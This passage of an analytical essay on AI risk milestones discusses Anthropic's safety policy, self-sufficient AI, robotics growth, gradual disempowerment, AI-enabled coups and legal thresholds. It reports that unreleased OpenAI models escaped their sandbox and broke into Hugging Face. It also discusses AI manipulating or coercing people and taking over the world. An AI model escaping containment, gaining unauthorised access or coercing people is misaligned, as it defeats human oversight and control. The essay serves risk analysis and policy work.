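- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep complete logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems;
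- assess systematically how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses;
- publish its findings in Risk Reports, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic had started much of this work before it crossed the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. On 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target, it completed a version of the safeguard-breaking goal limited to chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Preparing early is sensible because safeguards added only after the threshold is crossed may come too late. It also means that crossing the threshold changed less than one might expect.

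The clearest new duty is external review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a version with almost nothing removed, and publishes an opinion on the risks and the redactions. This review would address some of the problems with the August report, in which the public saw only "not yet twice as fast".

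However, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it crosses the research threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that the company had met the threshold because of future models, but that Mythos 5.2 had not. It could therefore argue that no current model triggers the mandatory review. The next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027. Anthropic may well arrange an outside review anyway, since one is on its list of planned measures, but the wording leaves room to avoid it. A better rule would apply as soon as the company determines that it has met the threshold, whatever the evidence.

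Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is stricter on paper, because OpenAI would have to halt further development at its Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's condition on speed is much harder to meet.

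Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a real problem, but the argument is also convenient for any company that would prefer not to stop. If every developer adopts it, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none will slow down.

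The policy retains two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither condition seems likely to hold today. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to be sure of a long lead, and few companies reveal enough about their safeguards for a competitor to judge them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

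Anthropic remains free to pause for other reasons. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy still relies mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock-market listing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. They objected to the research continuing at all. The policy has no threshold at which Anthropic must end that research regardless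 of what its competitors do.

Anthropic suggests one improvement in the policy, writing that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The entry-level researcher threshold could have served this purpose, as could a speed-up of 1.5, which Anthropic's system card had already reported by early autumn. A threshold at 1.5 could have required the company to give an outside reviewer its full data well before anyone had to decide whether a speed-up of 1.97 fell below the threshold of two.

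## From discovery to control of the physical world

Faster AI research produces better software, but software changes the physical world only when something acts on its output, such as a laboratory, a factory, a robot or a person following instructions. Physical control is the last step in the best-known route to world impact, although an AI can begin to exert it without machines of its own.

### Working through people

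Designing a new protein usually takes specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can do it by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five human proteins. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

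Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the result with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. In a second round, 128 of 182 designs bound to their targets, but the model made these by altering six existing small antibodies.

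Faisal (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a protein that binds is still far from being a working drug. But an 11% success rate isn't much of an obstacle if testing is cheap. If each design had the same independent chance of binding, a batch of 26 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one that binds.

Who did the physical work matters more for this link than the success rate. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that AI had brought slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires real laboratory work. Hiring a laboratory lowers that barrier. OpenAI set up this experiment, but an AI that could send emails and make payments might place a similar order itself.

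AI has also started to manage people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. These managers aren't good at the job yet. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

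### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence a milestone for AI control of the physical world, called *self-sufficient* AI. AI is self-sufficient when AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, robots and supporting industry, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

Just keeping the AIs switched on would take constant work. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, the AIs could at first rewrite their own code or train smaller versions of themselves, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but these gains run out. If better code raised a data centre's capacity from one million copies to 100 million, growth would then stop until somebody built another data centre. To build one, the AIs would have to mine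 quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations.

Over a longer period, a fully self-sufficient population of AIs would also have to replace exhausted raw materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what people know today, so the AIs must also be able to make discoveries.

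The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If people were still running the power stations when they died, even a very capable AI might not build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and its companies could take over slow suppliers. That is plausible for chip design, but less so for mines and power stations, which need permits and face objections from neighbours.

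Cotra chose this milestone partly for its connection to human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. The argument applies to AI that plans ahead and wants to keep running, but it doesn't rule out extinction by accident or through a weapon that AI helped someone build.

Self-sufficiency also isn't necessary for AI to take control. Cotra conceded that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in charge while people still did key physical jobs. The systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building missing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. She therefore warned against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards.

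Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep going for centuries.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy in production

Cotra later applied her three grades of automation to *AI production*, which covers chips, chip factories (fabs), the machines inside them, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI.

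Parity means that losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people. It is hard to apply here because the result depends on what disappears along with the AI. If all the machinery disappeared too, people would produce nothing, since nobody can etch a modern chip by hand. AI would then reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy, which means producing anything at all without people. If only the AI disappeared, people could carry on with conventional machines and software, so parity would be a much higher bar. A rule that used parity would have to specify which of these cases applies.

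Adequacy also doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. Suppose robots could make some chips without people, but the chip factories wore out faster than the robots could replace them. Production would decline until it stopped.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data than today's models need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

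Cotra argues that at production supremacy, human involvement would hinder the achievement of any measurable physical goal, from mining ore to blowing something up. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military. This grade comes far too late to serve as a warning, because AI systems could by then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

### Robot bodies and robot brains

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks all of this is much further away. In his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

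Cotra and Lee disagreed first about why humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, so improving it could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

Binder's history of remote-controlled machines supports Cotra on this point. People have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple hook that has no sense of touch, so crude hands can evidently do skilled work under good control.

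But Lee's stronger objection is that robots are expensive and need frequent repairs. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Remote-controlled machines don't answer this objection, because people mostly used them in places too dangerous for humans, where a high price was acceptable. For a self-sufficient robot population, the repair rate is decisive. If a robot breaks down after a week's work and other robots need more than a week to repair it, they can't even maintain themselves.

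Lee also argued from experience. Six years earlier he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that made them grew a great deal, but the robots are still far from everywhere. Self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to nearly all of them.

Cotra asked Lee whether they should extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts. About 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025, so with yearly doubling, annual output would reach 100 million in almost 13 years. Lee expected 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to begin.

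### What workers know

Lee's other main objection was that AI would lack the knowledge in workers' heads, such as which settings a particular chip-making machine needs. Cotra had two replies. She argued that companies have commercial reasons to train AI on those jobs, because the chip maker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She also argued that AI may become a good enough learner that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable but suspected that automation would help less than Cotra hoped, since companies have probably automated most of the routine tasks already, leaving work such as fixing machines when something unusual goes wrong.

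Cotra's first reply depends on companies bringing AI into their factories while the experts are still there to teach it. That would take years, and outsiders might be able to observe it. Her second reply depends on a general ability that researchers could test with any unfamiliar machine.

They largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years:

- how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easily people can repair them;
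- whether robotic hands improve;
- whether general-purpose robot software gets better at coping with small changes in its surroundings;
- how much of the work in chip factories and power stations machines do.

Lee regards humanoids as the most important sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role alongside specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the industry as a sign, whatever the robots' shape.

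Someone watching for these signs would miss the alternative that Cotra raised, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thought this might take decades of new science, but he wouldn't rule it out. The work could begin in a few ordinary-looking laboratories.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

If AI could do all human work, the speed of physical growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated this speed using *input-output analysis*, a method Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The estimate draws on US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another.

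The calculation looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest when they reinvest everything they produce. Let *x* be a list of each industry's output. *A* records the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs for each dollar of annual output. At a steady growth rate *g*, whatever remains after materials and wear goes into new capacity:

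$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,K\,x$$

*I* stands for total output. With only one industry, the formula reduces to

$$g = \frac{1 - a - d}{k}$$

Suppose producing a dollar of output a year takes 60 cents' worth of machines and buildings, and each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 40 cents can buy new machines, so *g* is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67 a year, and output doubles in about a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories are of little use without extra workers.

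The technical version, *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, prices a robot body at $30,000. A robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The table converts the growth rates into doubling times and adds the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 0.61 | 14 months |
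| Robots and computers at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories run at emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining gets costlier and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Including the cost of robots and computers hardly changes the result, because they would be a small part of everything the economy had to build. Even if they cost ten times as much, output would still double in just over two years at today's working hours.

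*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering investment returns. It assumes that a robot doing a $50,000 job would earn its employer at least $250,000 a year. If owners reinvested the money, the number of robots could double within months until the market was saturated.

### What could slow it down

Binder's estimate assumes that AI can already do all human work, so we can't use it to predict when AI will reach that point. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning.

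*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates the opposite view, that physical work is much harder to automate. In its example, AI automates mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, so people remain essential for some 80 years longer. The numbers in the example imply that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and that computing grows by only about 22% a year. If computing tripled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 15 years. The model shows that a long delay is possible, but the length depends on the difference in computing needs and the growth rate, and neither is well known.

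A few jobs that only people can do would slow growth less than one might expect. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers. Lee's mine in Chile is a problem for this argument, because the freed workers also have to be in the right place with the right skills. Even a twentyfold larger economy wouldn't be self-sufficient, because its remaining human workers could halt it by walking out.

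Chips are another possible bottleneck. One reader objected that chip-making is extremely complex and has long lead times, and that more spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of the capital the economy needed and that building more chip factories could compensate for slow ones, but he admitted that his data might not show a shortage within a larger industry. The objection deserves more weight here than in a forecast of total output, because a lack of chips could prevent AI from making more copies of itself even in an economy that produced plenty of steel.

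Oil would run short after output had grown about fourfold, but Binder found that an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear energy could still double about every two years. Construction time matters more at high growth rates. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a simple version of the effect,

$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

where *r* is the growth rate with no delay and *τ* is the time needed to build new capacity. If *r* is 1, output doubles in about 8 months with no delay, 12 months with a six-month delay and 20 months with a two-year delay.

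In Binder's faster case, production is redesigned for robots and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This case assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on regulation and permits. Governments decide how long permits take, so they could make growth much slower.

### The first doubling

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, because it makes many consumer goods and few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates how fast the United States could change the mix while keeping consumption constant. It uses energy production as a measure of the economy's size because everything else requires energy and power stations are slow to build.

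Energy production would double about four years after full automation and again roughly two years later. The number of robots would grow from almost zero to tens of millions within the first few years.

Employment figures could be misleading during this period. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factories while the boom lasted. A labour threshold based on job losses might therefore not be reached during the years when machines were becoming able to operate without people.

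### Robots in late 2026

The figures for established robots show no sign of this growth. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The total in use rose by 9% to five million. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026. At that rate, annual installations would double in around a decade.

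Production of newer types of robot is growing much faster, though from a small base. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that production had doubled every six months for humanoids and every ten months for four-legged robots. The trend for four-legged robots is better evidence, because customers use them for inspection and security, whereas most humanoids can't do much useful work and people mainly buy them for research or marketing.

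Robot prices are already low enough to make the economic argument plausible. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Some robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, as Binder notes, but these are narrow skills compared with repairing a chip factory.

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. Today's supply could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. They judged 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to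 10 million plausible. Their forecast excludes robots building other robots, which could speed up later growth.

### Visible, but late

Physical production is the easiest link for outsiders to observe. Satellites can photograph construction sites, grid operators know who has asked for power, and trade statistics record shipments of machinery. An official could count new robot factories without access to any AI company's models. Even on Binder's fast path, the first doubling of energy production would take years, and construction on that scale would be impossible to hide.

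How useful this warning is depends largely on the order of events. If Lee is right and robots develop slowly, governments might have decades to respond to the physical signs. If Cotra is right, AI research will have reached supremacy before most of the factories exist. Officials would then have to slow construction directed by systems far better at research than any person, while investors were making enormous profits and rival countries could continue. No country would want to stop first, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

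Cotra's ordering seems the better one to plan for, because AI research is already speeding up while most humanoid robots still can't do useful work. Factories would therefore be a poor first warning sign, although limits on permits, grid connections and chip supplies could still help slow things down. AI's involvement would be even harder to detect if it worked through people, since an order placed with a hired laboratory looks the same whether a person or an AI designed the protein.

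A better early measure would be the number of people that AI still needs. Cotra suggested mapping every step in producing AI, from mining to power supply, and tracking how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. She guessed that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. A fall to one million would show growing independence long before full self-sufficiency. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and the rest of humanity could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

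## Dangers that arrive by another route

Officials who relied on a rule built around self-directed research, recursion and physical control would learn little about harm that comes without those steps. They might examine every leading model, find that none can direct its own research, and conclude that serious danger is years away, while somebody was already using an ordinary model to make a weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route. To judge the overall risk, we also have to examine the other routes and the weaknesses that several routes share.

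Suppose the discovery route had a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe over some period and three other routes had a 2% chance each, all independent of one another. The total risk would be

$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.98^3 \approx 9.6\%$$

If a definition gave perfect warning of the discovery route, and governments always acted on it successfully, the total risk would fall to 5.9%. The definition would be well worth having, but about three-fifths of the risk would remain.

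### Institutions that need people less

On the slowest route, people would lose their influence over society through many small improvements in AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough, even if each system did what its owner asked.

People influence institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy and, less obviously, because institutions need them. Companies need staff, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a big enough strike can stop either. This influence weakens as AI takes over work and decisions. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to keep everyone else content, a problem some oil-dependent countries already have. The changes can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that run on AI use their profits to lobby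 for laws that make it easier to replace people.

Imagine a city that lets AI assess benefit claims, then draft the budget, then negotiate with its suppliers' AI. Officials approve each change because it saves money. Ten years later, nobody at city hall can explain the budget or write one without AI.

The city's AI never chose a research question or improved another AI, so the first two links of the discovery route are missing. It can also control the physical world without robots, because it decides where the money goes and people carry out the work.

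Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of laws. Laws that only AI can understand would leave people dependent on it. A labour threshold is more useful here than on the discovery route, because a slow process leaves time to act on a lagging indicator. But labour's share of income also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so officials would need the other measures too.

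Officials could also make an office work without its AI for a week, much as hospitals rehearse power cuts. If output collapsed, that would show the office depended on AI, but not necessarily that people had lost their influence. Hospitals also depend on electricity, which makes no decisions. Officials would still have to find out whether anybody understood the AI's decisions well enough to overrule them.

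*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the response has to come after release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would come too early for that part of the response.

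Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in history people have often pushed back. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

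This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. It's less reassuring about the later stages, because a strike works only while an institution needs its workers. People would have to notice what is happening early enough to resist while they are still needed.

### Replacing the followers

Anyone who wants to seize power needs followers, and followers can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this might happen:

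- The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI that is loyal to that person alone.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI that other institutions, including the armed forces, then adopt.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, developing weapons or planning strategy.

To see why numbers matter, suppose a plot needs *n* people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

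$$0.99^{n}$$

This is less than 1% for 500 people but about 82% for 20. The figures are only illustrative because real conspirators influence one another, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

The plotters set the goals, so their AI doesn't have to direct its own research. Recursion isn't necessary, though it could help by giving one company's leaders a model far ahead of everyone else's. The plotters may already have physical control if they command the police or the army.

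Most of the warning signs concern access and command: who can use the strongest models without the usual restrictions, whether a military AI would refuse an illegal order from top leaders, and how many people a government would need for a crackdown. Auditors can also look for secret loyalties, but only if the developer lets them examine the model and its training.

Governments can gain more power over their citizens without the latest AI models. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems in six countries, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a surveillance platform in China. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. For example, authorities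 pooled administrative records for law enforcement, and users often didn't follow the procedures meant to ensure human oversight.

These features didn't depend on especially accurate or advanced AI, so a high threshold for task scores or compute would probably have missed all six systems. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their sample can't show how common the problem is. Using AI for repression also isn't the same as using it to seize power, although it leaves a government better equipped to do so.

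### One dangerous skill

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by being very good at one thing, such as biological design, and available to someone who wants to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that the AI may be working exactly as its developers intended. It could let one motivated person do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money.

Here a person supplies all the missing links in the causal route. The person chooses the question, uses the existing model without any recursion, and either does the physical laboratory work or hires a laboratory to do it.

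A broad score could be very misleading about how dangerous a narrow model is. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, can't read a sentence and would score close to zero on a test of general mental ability. It is a tool for legitimate research, but an equally narrow model with a more dangerous speciality would get the same score.

Evaluators therefore need specific tests. They can check whether a model answers laboratory questions as well as trained virologists do. They can also give beginners a harmless practice task and compare those who use the model with those who have only a search engine, because a model that only repeats textbook material adds little danger. After release, developers can watch for attempts to get around safeguards, and companies that make DNA to order can report suspicious requests.

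### Capability and power

None of these dangers is visible from a model's abilities alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* helps explain why by distinguishing capability from power. It defines *capability* as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and *power* as the ability to modify the environment, which depends on factors such as which accounts an AI can use and who has to approve its actions.

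One example is Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", which combines capability with power. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people are forms of power, because somebody has to put the AI in a position to do them. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window could be very dangerous if it controlled a power grid.

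Sienicki and Sienicki express a related idea as a gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The first term on the right stands for what AI systems can do at time *t*, and the second for how well developers, governments and other institutions can monitor and stop them. The two have no common unit, so nobody can do the subtraction. But the formula is still useful because it shows that the danger can grow while every model stays the same, for instance if a company dismisses the people who check its AI's decisions.

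Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep even very capable AI as a tool by refusing to let it act without oversight. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, however careful everyone else is. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also cites $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies.

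A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision, so the study is better evidence of reliance than of a transfer of power. But gradual disempowerment could start with this kind of reliance. The contracts matter for the risk of a coup, though they don't show how much authority the military gives AI. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay.

A harder problem for the distinction is that some capabilities are ways of getting power. When OpenAI's unreleased models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, they gained access that nobody had meant to give them. *Control Inversion*, an essay featured in the newsletter Import AI (2025), predicts in its subtitle that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If an AI can't hack or manipulate its way past restrictions, a list of its permissions is a good guide to its power, and evaluators should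 record that list alongside its test scores. An AI that can get past restrictions could gain power beyond what the list shows.

### Separate definitions for separate dangers

The obvious reply to the charge of false assurance is to define several routes and test for each. Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar alongside their AGI score, listing seven strategically important kinds of AI and noting that some could arrive before AGI and others after it.

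| Kind of AI | What it can do | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Narrow misuse |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Narrow misuse, or help with a coup |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | AI that escapes human control |
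| AGI | Match a well-educated adult's mental skills | None in particular |
| Recursive AI | Do all AI research without people and create markedly better AI | Discovery and recursion |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in almost every field | A possible result of recursion |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | A late stage of gradual disempowerment |

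Recursive AI and Replacement AI show why separate definitions help. Recursive AI could exist in one company's data centres while employment elsewhere stayed the same. Replacement AI could in principle come from decades of ordinary work by human researchers. A government worried about Recursive AI would want inspectors in the laboratories, but a government preparing for Replacement AI would have to work out how people keep an income and a political voice once nobody needs their labour.

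These definitions would need rewording before anyone could use them for early warning. Recursive AI has to work without human input, but Anthropic crossed its own threshold while people were still doing much of the research. Replacement AI has to make human labour obsolete, and people might lose most of their influence before that happened. Read literally, Pandemic AI has to produce a pathogen as well as engineer it, which would exclude a model that leaves the laboratory work to a person. The gaps are understandable in one-sentence definitions from a paper about something else, and most would be easy to fix.

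More seriously, no entry covers people using AI to seize power. This danger would be hard to add to a list of what AI can do, because it depends on whom the AI obeys.

Adding tests to the list also makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven tests wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 30% of harmless models will fail at least one test. With twenty tests, the figure would be 64%. Developers who see constant false alarms will stop taking the alarms seriously. Each test also needs its own experts.

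Even a very long list would be incomplete. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category, and the analysis includes only risks that people have already thought of. Defining the steps that many routes share would be more practical. An AI that can break into computers, obtain money without supervision or deceive the people overseeing it is more dangerous on almost any route, including some that nobody has described.

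Some dangers may not depend on AI's abilities. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause major social upheaval before such AI exists. No test of a model would warn of this upheaval. It would work like a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

### A safety net for unknown routes

Broad scores and input thresholds aren't tied to a particular route, so they might catch models that a list of routes would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found various AI abilities are highly correlated with the compute used in pre-training, the main stage of a model's training. If that also holds for abilities nobody has tested, a model trained with ten times as much compute as any before it is a likely place to find harmful abilities that nobody expected.

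Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and the model can't lower that figure by failing a test on purpose. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, in three years a model just below the limit will be as capable as one that would need 27 times as much compute today. A score on a broad test would reflect that improvement, but only after training and only until the test saturated.

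Neither threshold would reliably catch a small, specialised biological model, and neither would be very relevant to the surveillance systems that Sania and colleagues studied. The thresholds also don't account for changes in how people use an old model. A model that was below both at its release in 2026 could be running half a city's services by 2030.

For unknown abilities, compute is probably the better first filter because it gives the earliest notice. A broad score is a sensible second check because it can identify a model that is much stronger than its compute would suggest. A model that crosses either threshold should undergo an open-ended examination, in which testers look for anything dangerous it can do rather than only working through a list. For dangers that come from the way people use AI, governments would have to monitor institutions as well as models. They could start by requiring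 organisations to report every serious case in which staff couldn't explain or reverse an AI's decision.

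## Turning a definition into a legal trigger

Some campaigners want an international ban on AGI, and define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argued that such a ban would fail as law. A rule that applies only after the outcome occurs can't prevent it, and nobody would be left to enforce the rule after an extinction.

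### Banning an outcome

Read literally, a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction doesn't have this flaw, because a company would break it by building such a system, before anyone had died. But it would be hard to prove in court that a system that had never hurt anyone could cause extinction, since only the catastrophe itself would prove it conclusively. The company would deny the danger, experts would disagree, and a cautious regulator would wait for better evidence. In practice, the rule would therefore apply too late, much as Hernandez says.

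Laws in other fields avoid the problem by acting on an earlier step. European authorities can fine a company for protecting personal data badly, even if nobody has stolen any. Under US export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. For AI, Hernandez suggests naming precursors, such as the ability to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. These examples are only illustrative, but each is a step on a causal route. The proposal amounts to writing a route definition into law, with a threshold at each step where duties begin.

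Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, with its thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. These numbers are clear, but they aren't bans. International inspectors use the two weights to plan their checks, because a country might be able to make a bomb from that much material. The missile figures come from export guidelines. A country can legally hold tonnes of plutonium as long as inspectors can account for it. The precedent therefore gives more support to a threshold that triggers inspections than to one that makes a machine illegal.

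Inspectors also know from physics how much plutonium a bomb needs. One commenter pointed out that researchers could work out a critical mass through fairly safe experiments, but that nobody knows the equivalent for AGI, and looking for it by experiment could cause the accident.

### Precise rules and vague rules

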